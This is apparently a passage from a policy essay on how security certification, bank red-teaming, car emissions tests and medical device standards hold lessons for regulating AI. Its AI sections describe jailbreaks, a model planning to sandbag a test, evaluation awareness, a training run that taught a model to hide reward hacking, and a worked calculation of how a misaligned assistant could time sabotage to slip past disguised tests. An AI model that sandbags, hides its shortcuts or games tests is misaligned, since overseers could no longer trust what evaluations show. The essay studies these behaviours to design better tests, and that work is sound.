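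The smart-card version has problems outside smart cards. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs a group of attack experts at the secure-device industry body GlobalPlatform, notes in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that evaluators apply it to products it wasn't meant for because there are few accepted alternatives. Connected devices mostly face remote attacks, and their makers can often patch them, whereas a card in someone's wallet is hard to update. The scoring also takes little account of attacks that combine several flaws. On all these points, an AI model is closer to a connected device than to a smart card.

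O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic for his group, and they could also change the scores of ordinary products. Suppose an attack once took an expert three months, which scores 16 points. If a merely proficient attacker with an AI agent can now do it in two weeks, the attack scores only 5. The product's rating should then fall from Moderate to Basic, even though the product hasn't changed. The manual partly anticipates this by noting that freely available tools can remove the need for expertise.

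### Checklists against experts

The United States used to certify products at assurance levels, like other countries, but came to think the results were hard to compare. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme, switched to protection profiles, which set specific functional and test requirements for a type of product. Government agencies, vendors, laboratories and academics define these requirements (NIAP, 2023). Vendors disagree about when the switch happened. Forum Systems dates it to October 2009, while Black Box's *NIAP certification vs EAL certification for security testing* says NIAP stopped accepting the old evaluations in 2013, to get "achievable, repeatable, testable" results.

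The US had good reasons for the change. With a detailed profile, it is harder for a vendor to leave the awkward parts of a product out of the evaluation, and the vendor knows what to prepare for. It also saves time. One defender complained that the old process was so slow that laboratories were evaluating products no longer on sale.

In September 2012, all the countries in the recognition agreement accepted the idea of shared profiles, which they expected to help produce "repeatable, comparable, effective" results, according to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement*. They also planned to recognise other evaluations only up to EAL2, though two countries objected. Worldwide recognition now stops at EAL2 for evaluations without a shared profile. European countries recognise one another's certificates under a separate agreement, described in Secura's *Common Criteria for Software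 and Embedded Products*.

A month later Gerald Krummeck, who ran a German evaluation laboratory, attacked the plan in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012). He didn't mind a doctor using a checklist as a reminder, but he would walk out if the doctor could diagnose only the diseases on the list. He argued that two products of the same type differ in ways no list foresees, and that an evaluation that is only a checklist "has no value at all". He would accept two evaluators reaching different verdicts if each gave reasons that someone else could check.

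Krummeck's laboratory sold the expert judgement he was defending, but his argument is still a good one. "No value at all" goes too far, since a checklist can catch a vendor who forgot to encrypt passwords. One reader pointed out that a laboratory could make its work repeatable by documenting its tests, without anyone dictating them in advance, and Krummeck agreed. Another replied that the new approach did not change vulnerability analysis, the one area where some subjectivity was acceptable.

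The latest edition of the standard goes further and supports both an "attack-based" and a "specification-based" approach, according to ISO/IEC's guide to it, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). In the first, evaluators design tests for the particular product, and the developer cannot anticipate all of them. In the second, they work only from a predefined list and do no penetration testing tailored to the product. ISO/IEC openly accepts that new attacks may then go untested. In practice, American profiles usually keep the lowest level of vulnerability analysis, so evaluators still search for publicly known flaws but no longer look for unknown ones.

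European smart cards are the best-known case of the attack-based approach. EU and national rules for identity documents require at least EAL4 together with AVA_VAN.5, according to Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020). The industry also has a standing group of experts that helps maintain the scoring rules and a shared catalogue of attacks. The group draws on certification bodies, laboratories, developers and users, according to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*.

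A laboratory must consider every type of attack in the catalogue, but the ENISA draft warns against treating it as a complete list and encourages laboratories to look for new attacks. The catalogue is therefore a minimum, whereas a specification-based evaluation tests only what is on its list. The draft also expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip, and a laboratory that departs from this must explain why to the certification body. The published catalogue only outlines the attacks, and the certification bodies hold the details.

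This is hard to keep up. Boswell described an ever-growing number of attacks to fit into each evaluation, and put repeatability at the top of his list of challenges. An attack also has to mature before evaluators can require it. Researchers first show that it works in ideal conditions, then make it practical, and only then can the community agree on a rating. Boswell observed that smart-card evaluation had shifted from laboratory-led to criteria-led, so even the experts' system may slowly be turning into a checklist.

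The approach hasn't spread far beyond smart cards either. They accounted for about half of all Common Criteria certificates between 1999 and 2017 but 98% of those listed at AVA_VAN.5 (Slegers, 2017, *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*). One reason is probably that banks and governments lose money when criminals copy their cards, so they have a reason to insist that testing include serious attacks. An AI developer bears only a small part of the harm if someone uses its model to attack a hospital.

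AI also lacks the shared catalogue. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), researchers who find a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies about it. The UK institute does pass its findings to the companies concerned, but an industry-wide catalogue would also require rivals to learn from each other's failures.

### Two flaws that the laboratories missed

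In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found a flaw, later named ROCA, in a software library for security chips made by the German company Infineon. The library created keys for RSA encryption, which depends on two large secret prime numbers. To save time, it chose primes with a particular structure, which left so few possibilities that an attacker could work out a private key from the public one. The researchers estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing, and a 1,024-bit key less than $80.

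Laboratories had evaluated the chips and the library under the Common Criteria at EAL5 with additional requirements, and some of the products also held FIPS 140 certificates. The flaw had been in products for about five years, since at least 2012. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with affected chips and had to suspend their digital certificates in November 2017.

The researchers found the problem by studying the keys that the chips produced, without the design documents that an evaluation laboratory receives. Evaluators may have missed it because the Common Criteria manual excludes weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm from vulnerability analysis and covers only whether the product implements the algorithm correctly. It is debatable whether a faulty way of choosing primes is a weakness in the algorithm or an error in its implementation, and such a flaw can easily go unchecked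 because no one is clearly responsible for finding it.

The second case is more troubling for defenders of testing by expert attack. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, published EUCLEAK, a flaw in how Infineon's library made another kind of digital signature. The time one calculation took varied slightly with a secret number, so an attacker with the device could record the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes and later recover its secret key. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to accounts. The attack needed physical access, skill and roughly €10,000 of equipment, so it was no threat to most users.

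The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis. The smart-card community specialises in attacks that measure a chip's emissions, and its catalogue includes them. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been under 2%. Either the chance was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations were far from independent. The second explanation is at least partly true, because laboratories build on earlier evaluations of the same component. This saves a great deal of work, but if the first laboratory overlooks something, later ones may not check that part again.

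Both discoveries came from outsiders who could choose their target and work on it for as long as they liked. A laboratory with three months to cover a whole chip is in a worse position. But the two cases don't show that the laboratories achieved little, because when a laboratory finds a flaw before a chip goes on sale, the maker fixes it and the public usually hears nothing.

### What the statistics can show

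*sec-certs* (2023) covers the whole certification record rather than just the famous cases. The project, which includes some of the researchers behind ROCA, uses software to read thousands of certification documents and match certified products to entries in a public vulnerability database. It found that products certified against certain security requirements tended to have fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. It also traces references between certificates, which helps people find other products that contain a faulty component. This would have helped identify the products that used the Infineon library.

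These correlations can't show whether certification made anything safer. High levels of vulnerability analysis go mostly to smart cards, which run small programs, while operating systems have millions of lines of code and are evaluated at lower levels. Smart cards would probably have fewer reported flaws even if nobody had certified them. Popular products and products that anyone can download attract more researchers, while chip makers often share technical details only under confidentiality agreements, which keeps many researchers away. A flaw may also lie in a part of the product that the vendor left out of the security target. The data set has no matched group of uncertified products for comparison.

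The American switch offers a better comparison. Someone could count the serious flaws that emerged in one type of product, such as firewalls, within three years of certification, before and after the switch, then do the same for countries that kept the older method. It would be better still to run an experiment in which a regulator planted known flaws in a few products and sent copies to laboratories of both kinds without telling them. This would also work for AI. A developer could deliberately weaken a model's safeguards in several ways, and a regulator could see which testers noticed.

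### Attacking a bank by law

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires expert attack without listing the attacks. It makes the more important banks and other financial firms undergo **threat-led penetration testing**. The authorities select the firms, and each must normally be tested at least every three years, though its authority can ask for more or less frequent tests.

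First, a specialist intelligence provider studies who might attack this particular bank and how, and proposes scenarios. A small control team inside the bank chooses at least three, one of which may be a threat that doesn't exist yet. A red team then attacks the live systems behind the bank's important services for at least twelve weeks. The bank's defenders don't know it is a test. Afterwards, they review the attack with the red team, and the bank draws up a plan to fix what went wrong.

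The law also regulates who carries out the attacks. Under detailed rules the Commission adopted in 2025, an outside red team needs a leader with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The largest banks must always use outside testers. Other banks may use their own staff, but must bring in outsiders for every third test.

If the red team gets stuck, the control team can help it, for instance by giving it a password, so that the test still shows what an attacker could do from there. The rules of the invented network test did not allow such help.

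DORA tests have no pass mark. The authority confirms that the test followed the rules, and the bank has to deal with what the red team found. A bank therefore gains less from a weak test than a vendor who needs a certificate does, though it still chooses and pays its testers and may prefer to have less to fix. The authority's test managers follow the test from the start, which should make a weak attack harder to hide.

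But nobody can compare two banks' results from these tests, because each bank faced different attackers with different plans, and twelve weeks of skilled work is too expensive for every small firm to undertake. DORA hasn't been in force for a full three-year cycle. Central banks had run similar tests under voluntary frameworks for years, so the method is familiar, but there is little public evidence of how much safer it makes a bank.

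Security tests can stay adversarial when the law requires them. They did for smart cards and banks, where the rules fix the attacker's strength, time or qualifications and let the tester choose the attacks. They stayed much less adversarial under the American profiles, where the rules fix the attacks. But adversarial effort doesn't guarantee coverage. EUCLEAK shows that good attackers can all miss the same flaw for 14 years, and a law that demands more of the same expertise won't necessarily prevent that. Smart cards and banks also have a small group of specialists who meet repeatedly, and customers who can afford them. It isn't clear that AI testing will have either advantage.

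### Fixed attacks and AI safeguards

AI researchers have run into the same problem with fixed lists of attacks. A developer tests a defence against known attacks and reports that few succeeded, but a real attacker will study the defence and change the attack to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). A compliance test with a fixed set of attacks could therefore certify a defence that stops only those attacks.

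Davies reported in December 2025 that his team had jailbroken every leading model it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes, so one average score for "safeguards" would be misleading. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the improvements in resistance to the engineering work that companies had put into their safeguards. This is good news for regulation, because a rule can make a company do more of that work.

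Safeguards had improved further by mid-2026. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. Two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000.

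A price is in some ways a better measure than a pass rate on fixed attacks, and it is close to what the attack-potential score was meant to measure. It also shows how far the testing went. If the whole $14,000 paid for an expert at $100 an hour, it would buy 140 hours, or about three and a half weeks, compared with about three person-months of testing for a new smart-card chip. On the Common Criteria table, a three-and-a-half-week attack by an expert with public information and a laptop would score 10 points, just enough for Enhanced-Basic. A regulator that set a minimum price would have to measure the price again whenever someone found a cheaper attack.

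### A standard for red-teaming

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on a document about AI red-teaming, numbered 42119-7. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025, and DIN, the German standards institute, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. The document will give guidance for all kinds of AI on how to identify risks, choose objectives and attack methods, and plan and carry out red-teaming. A companion document on judging the quality of systems that generate text also covers red-teaming, and ISO/IEC says a working group has prepared a draft of it.

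Shared terms and records would make it easier to compare red-team reports and repeat successful attacks. But a company following such guidance could still hire two inexperienced testers for an afternoon and describe the exercise in the shared terms. To prevent that, a standard has to specify a minimum number of weeks, the experience testers need and the access they get. The rules for banks already specify time and experience.

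A harmonised European standard may be the wrong place for those minimums, because the Commission prefers requirements about products to requirements about people. DORA avoided this problem because financial regulators drafted the detailed rules and the Commission adopted them as law. The EU could do the same for AI and leave the standards committees to settle the terms and the record-keeping.

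## What happens when developers and models know the test

Smart-card makers and banks can't prepare for every attack, because the tester chooses which ones to use. But under most compliance rules, a company knows the test months in advance and can use that time to raise its score without making the product safer. A developer can train a model to do well on the test, or try many versions in private and submit the one that scores highest. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently during it, even if nobody at the company wanted it to. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

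### Cars tuned to the laboratory

Car makers are the best-measured example of building a product for its test. Until 2017 the EU measured a new car's carbon dioxide emissions on rollers in a laboratory, over a fixed cycle of about 20 minutes with gentle acceleration. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with fuel records from about a million cars. In 2001 cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory. By 2015 the gap had grown to about 42%.

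Most of this was legal. Carmakers could, for example, test at up to 30°C and declare a figure 4% below the one they had measured. The official average for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 120 in 2015. With each year's gap between test and road emissions added, the average fell only from about 185 grams to 170, so less than a third of the official improvement occurred on the road.

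Volkswagen broke the law by selling diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The emission controls worked properly during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the violation in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference between test and road emissions in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board.

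The EU responded by making on-road testing compulsory. Since September 2017 new models have had to drive for 90 to 120 minutes in normal traffic while instruments measure their nitrogen oxide emissions. Engineers can't tune a car to one test cycle, because no two trips are the same. In 2014 the ICCT found that modern diesels emitted an average of about seven times the legal limit on the road. Diesels approved under the new rules have done far better in independent tests.

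But nobody can repeat a road trip exactly, so the EU had to allow a margin for error. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.43 times. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to relax the limit. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case.

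For carbon dioxide, the EU kept a laboratory test but made it more realistic. Using German drivers' fuel records, the ICCT found that the gap between test results and actual driving was about 8% for cars from 2018 and about 14% for cars from 2022. Carmakers were probably learning to do well on the new test too, although changes in how people drive can also affect the gap. New cars now carry meters that record their actual fuel use, so the Commission can measure the gap directly.

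An AI developer can train towards a test by accident. Gasser and colleagues note that OpenAI found parts of several standard benchmarks had inadvertently ended up in GPT-4's training data. Researchers can measure the effect by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. The comparison takes some work, but a regulator could repeat it every year for any test it relied on.

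### Choosing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few developers, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, had benefited from extensive private testing there. They could enter several versions of a model, look at the scores and publish only some of them. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. There was also no guarantee that the version in the public ranking was the one customers could use.

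Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the best score would overstate their quality, because every score contains some luck. If that luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ, some of the gain is real, but a reader of the ranking can't tell how much.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that training on data from the site could raise a model's rank significantly, and that some developers had much more of this data than others. The site's operators replied that it is not unfair to other developers when one submits more models for testing. That is reasonable for a website meant to help developers learn what people like, but the same practice would ruin a legal pass mark.

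The cheap version of the invented network test passes any model that breaks in at most once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% per attempt passes only about 15% of the time. If the company can take the whole test ten times and submit one result, its chance of getting at least one pass is about 80%, and the result it submits would be genuine. A regulator could require companies to register every run in advance and report them all, but it would have trouble detecting an unregistered run on a company's own computers, and a company with a copy of the test can always practise.

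### When a model recognises the test

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of the reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model. Documents in the test had told the model that a high biology score would prevent its release. It worked out the correct answers, then planned to get some wrong to stay below a 50% threshold. But it then considered that the situation might be a test of its ethics, and submitted the correct answers. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. The model could plan it only because it knew the threshold, which any company or model can look up if it is in a published standard.

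Measuring evaluation awareness is difficult because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were tests. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Asking a model shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

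By 2026 this awareness was making some tests uninformative. Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic and found no serious misbehaviour, but the model often said it was probably being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. In Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI's o3, covert actions nearly doubled when the researchers removed signs of awareness, which suggests that Apollo was right to be cautious. Developers now consider the problem in tests of dangerous capabilities too. The assessment of chemical and biological risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

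Kovařík and colleagues use an example to show how much such awareness matters. A company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it only if it writes no insecure code in any of them. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1% of its tasks at random, the tests would almost certainly catch it, so 1,000 clean results would lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this argument naive because it depends on the assistant behaving the same way in tests as in real use. The table shows what happens if a misaligned assistant recognises some of the tests and behaves perfectly in those.

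| Share of tests recognised | Chance of misalignment after 1,000 clean results |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 99% | 48% |
| All | 50% |

At 50% recognition, the tests are still very informative. At 90%, they provide only about as much evidence as 100 unrecognised tests, and at 100% the company has learned nothing about misalignment. Models will probably move down this table if a published test never changes, because its tasks and scoring rules spread across the internet and into training data. Developers can filter out the test itself, but it is harder to filter out everything people write about it.

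The 50% starting point is only an illustration. Most current models probably pass most tests because they are able and inclined to behave well, but the test can no longer show which models these are.

### Google's accidental penalty

Evaluators often look for evaluation awareness, and for cheating in general, by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers can easily spoil this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

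During the run, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, according to the passage from Google's report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took about 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating slightly less, although it was cheating about a quarter more.

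This was a small run that Google did not use for any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But in a similar run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was the likely cause. Kovařík and colleagues cite a similar OpenAI result, in which a model penalised for deceptive reasoning learned to hide the signs and continued the behaviour.

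A standard that required a model's reasoning to be free of suspicious remarks would give every developer a reason to apply this penalty on purpose. Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, and a law could require the same of other companies. An inspector would then have to examine how each company trained its models, because the reasoning would look clean whether or not the company had penalised it. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is exceptionally good at this, but nobody knew when it was released because the benchmark did not yet exist.

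### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue about perplexity as a measure for limiting AI capabilities. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, researchers take the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the log-perplexity, or loss. A lower loss means better predictions. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69 in natural logarithms.

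In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed this as a shared measure for all developers. He thinks AI's abilities come mainly from getting better at prediction, and expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects models to become more aware of being tested. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders took up the idea of limits in *People must remain in control of the future*.

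A regulator might well like a single number that doesn't depend on a list of hacking tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A limit on loss would also cover dangers that nobody has thought of testing for, provided those dangers come with better prediction.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports his figures for two OpenAI models.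 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

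Even honest companies would need to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2, but one treats the word as a single token and the other as two. Their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.6, so the second appears much closer to the limit. OpenAI's staff replied that this was easy to correct, and they are right, because companies can measure loss per character instead.

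People disagree more about deliberate gaming. One commenter on Davidmanheim's post thought a developer could easily worsen its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other measures, but agrees that a developer could game it by sabotaging the model's predictions on the test text. Keeping that text secret would make this harder.

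The first objection seems stronger. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports publishing the figures but points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the progress came from training after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that models with published weights improve about 52% as fast as the best such models even when their perplexity stays the same, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, since companies would put more effort into training that the limit didn't cover.

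Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures fill the gap he identified, but they bring back the problem of evaluation awareness, because a finished model can recognise a test of its abilities and do badly on it. Any limit on capability also gives developers an incentive to make the model look weak, and a regulator will find it hard to prove that a model can do better than it scored.

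### Keeping the questions secret

If nobody outside the testing body has seen the questions, developers can't train on them or practise in private. But when a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can record every question, so each use makes the test less secret. A developer tested in March could use the recorded questions to prepare the model it submits in September. The testing body can avoid this by running the model on its own secure computers, if the developer will hand over the weights.

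Keeping test questions secret is fair to companies as long as none of them knows more than the others, but the differences in access to Chatbot Arena's data show that some may. Secrecy is hardest on a company that wants to appeal, because the company can't argue that a question was wrong or ambiguous without seeing it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to see their file when an EU institution decides against them, though it also protects legitimate secrets. A workable compromise would be to let an independent expert examine the disputed questions, or to show them to the company and then retire them. Retiring questions requires a large reserve, which is expensive if each question is a simulated company network.

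When a test is kept secret, the testing body can repeat its own result, but outside researchers cannot check it. Secrecy also does little to prevent evaluation awareness, because a question the model has never seen may still look like a test question.

### Varying the test at random

A regulator could instead publish a program that generates tests and choose each model's tests at random. The program might place the payroll database behind different defences each time. A company could practise on as many versions as it liked, but to do well it would have to change how the model behaves on all of them. If the program covers enough of what real attackers face, training for the test would make the model safer.

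With randomly chosen tasks, companies would face different questions, and some would fail through bad luck. Suppose the rule allows a model to succeed on at most 50% of tasks, and the model's true success rate is 45%. With 50 random tasks, it has about a 20% chance of wrongly failing. With 500 tasks, the chance is only about 1%, so a regulator can make a random test fairer by paying for more tasks.

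The same luck makes appeals risky. A model with a true rate of 55% should fail, but it will pass a 50-task test about 28% of the time. If a company that fails can demand one new draw, the chance rises to 49%, which gives the company the same kind of advantage as private attempts. A single 100-task test would use no more tasks than the two draws, and the model would pass it only about 18% of the time. Appeals should therefore examine whether the tester made a mistake, not grant a new draw simply because the company failed.

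A randomly generated test can still be reproduced. If the regulator records the random number used to generate it and publishes that number after the verdict, anyone with the test-generating program can rebuild the same tasks.

Random variation helps with evaluation awareness only if the tests look like real use. Kovařík and colleagues mention a computer simulation in which researchers tried to keep digital organisms from reproducing too fast by checking them in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly during the checks and fast the rest of the time. When Charles Ofria, who worked on the simulation, made the checks impossible to recognise, the organisms evolved to reproduce fast only some of the time, at random, so some still passed the checks.

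A misaligned coding assistant could do the same. Suppose its goal is to sabotage as many of 10,000 real tasks as possible, but it must first pass 1,000 tests that detect all sabotage and that it cannot tell from real tasks. Its best strategy is to sabotage about one task in a thousand. This gives it a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it would sabotage about ten real tasks. If it could recognise the tests, it could pass them all and then sabotage all 10,000 real tasks. In this example, disguising the tests reduces the expected number of sabotaged tasks from 10,000 to about four.

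### Testing without warning

A week after exposing Volkswagen, the EPA told car makers that it would start testing cars under driving conditions they could not predict. An AI regulator could similarly open ordinary customer accounts and test the product that people use, so that a company could not submit a specially prepared version. If the tests resembled normal requests, the model would also be less likely to recognise them as tests.

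This works best for testing safeguards. A tester with an ordinary account can check whether a model produces forbidden images, but can't remove its safeguards to see what it can do, or examine its internal activations. The deeper access that Apollo wants requires the company's cooperation, so the company will know about the test. A company may also notice an account that keeps asking about nerve agents and close it, which would be a good result for its safeguards but would end the test.

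Unannounced tests are unfair if the authority only tests companies it already dislikes, so it should choose at least some companies at random. The tests can also be hard to repeat, because a company may update its model the next day. Anti-doping officials in sport also arrive without warning, but they divide the athlete's sample into two bottles, and an athlete who tests positive can have the second one analysed. AI companies could similarly be required to keep every released version of their models for a few years, and the authority could keep a full record of its requests and the answers. A company could then rerun the test on the same version and challenge the result, even though it had no chance to prepare for the original test.

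## What written tests leave out: lessons from medical devices

Even an unannounced test can miss a danger if its designers never thought of the conditions that produce it. Medical devices are useful for studying such gaps because manufacturers have tested them against written standards for decades. Several countries also keep registers of hip replacements, so researchers can compare predictions based on the tests with what happened to patients. A hip implant has one function and its behavior doesn't change through learning after the operation, so its failures ought to be easier to foresee than those of an AI model.

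### A metal hip and its wear test

DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, began selling the ASR artificial hip in 2003. It had a metal ball that turned inside a metal cup fixed into the pelvis. In the resurfacing version, the ball was a cap over the patient's own thigh bone. In the ASR XL, the ball sat on a metal stem inside the bone. Most artificial hips had a plastic cup, which sheds particles as it wears, and makers hoped metal would last longer in younger, more active patients.

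Laboratories measure wear in artificial hips with a machine that imitates walking. The international standard for this test, ISO 14242-1, dates from 2002. The machine moves the joint through five million steps in a bath of calf serum, under a load that peaks at about 3,000 newtons, or four times the weight of a 75 kg person. At one step a second, the test takes 58 days. The laboratory then measures how much material the joint has lost. The standard specifies these conditions but sets no limit on wear.

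It also fixes the cup at an angle equivalent to a tilt of roughly 45 degrees in a patient. Surgeons aim for a similar angle but often miss. In 2011, Callanan and colleagues reported that only 63% of the cups in 1,823 hip operations at a Boston hospital lay between 30 and 45 degrees.

When the cup of a metal hip implant sits at too steep an angle, the load moves towards its upper rim. The thin film of fluid that keeps the metal surfaces mostly apart breaks down there, so the ball grinds against the edge and releases cobalt and chromium into the surrounding tissue. In some patients, this debris destroyed muscle and bone.

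The ASR was especially sensitive to the angle because its cup was shallow. Its bearing surface covered roughly 150 degrees of arc, depending on the size, while a full hemisphere covers 180. This put the ASR's rim about 15 degrees closer to the middle of the cup, so the upper rim of an ASR cup at 45 degrees was in the same position as that of a hemispherical cup at 60. The standard test held both designs at the same angle, although the ASR left the surgeon much less room for error.

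Researchers saw the effect of steep cups in patients before they reproduced it in the laboratory. In 2008, De Haan and colleagues studied resurfaced hips of several makes and found higher blood levels of cobalt and chromium in patients whose cups were steeper than 55 degrees. A year later, Leslie and colleagues at the University of Leeds tilted the cups steeply in a simulator, and wear rose several-fold. It rose further when they let the ball and cup separate slightly on each step, as happens in some patients. Simulators could reproduce these conditions, but the standard didn't require testing them.

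By then the hip registers had found the problem. The Australian register reported an unusually high rate of repeat operations for the ASR from 2007, and DePuy withdrew the hip there in late 2009. It recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received one. New figures from the register for England and Wales showed that about 12% of patients with the ASR resurfacing hip and 13% of those with the ASR XL had needed a repeat operation within five years. Smith and colleagues later used the same register to estimate a five-year rate of 1.6% for younger women with a common type of metal ball and plastic cup.

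Langton and colleagues, who followed 505 ASR hips in northern England, estimated in 2011 that 25% of the resurfacings and 49% of the ASR XLs had failed by six years. Their rates were probably higher because they followed patients for longer and actively looked for problems. Unlike the resurfacing, the ASR XL has an extra connection where the ball fits onto the stem. Six ASR XL patients had relatively little wear between ball and cup but considerable damage at this connection. A committee that had added steep angles to the test in 2003 would still have missed those failures.

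An American guide for testing metal and ceramic hips under harsher conditions appeared in 2015. ISO added a test for steep cups and misaligned joints, ISO 14242-4, to its series in 2018, eight years after the recall. Data from the Australian register had revealed the problem after about four years, and nobody had to understand the cause first. This is a good reason for an AI regulator to spend some of its money on collecting incident reports, although a failed hip implant is much easier to count than a cyber attack that a model may have contributed to.

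### Approval by resemblance

The ASR XL reached American patients without a clinical trial. Under the 510(k) process, the FDA clears a device if its maker shows "substantial equivalence" to one already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use and the same technology, or differ in technology only in ways that raise no new kinds of safety question and leave it at least as safe and effective. Devices already on sale when the law changed in 1976 could serve as the starting point for later comparisons.

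In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ASR XL's ancestry through 95 earlier devices, going back more than five decades. Some of the oldest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. The ASR XL also combined features from different earlier devices, so no earlier patient had received them all together.

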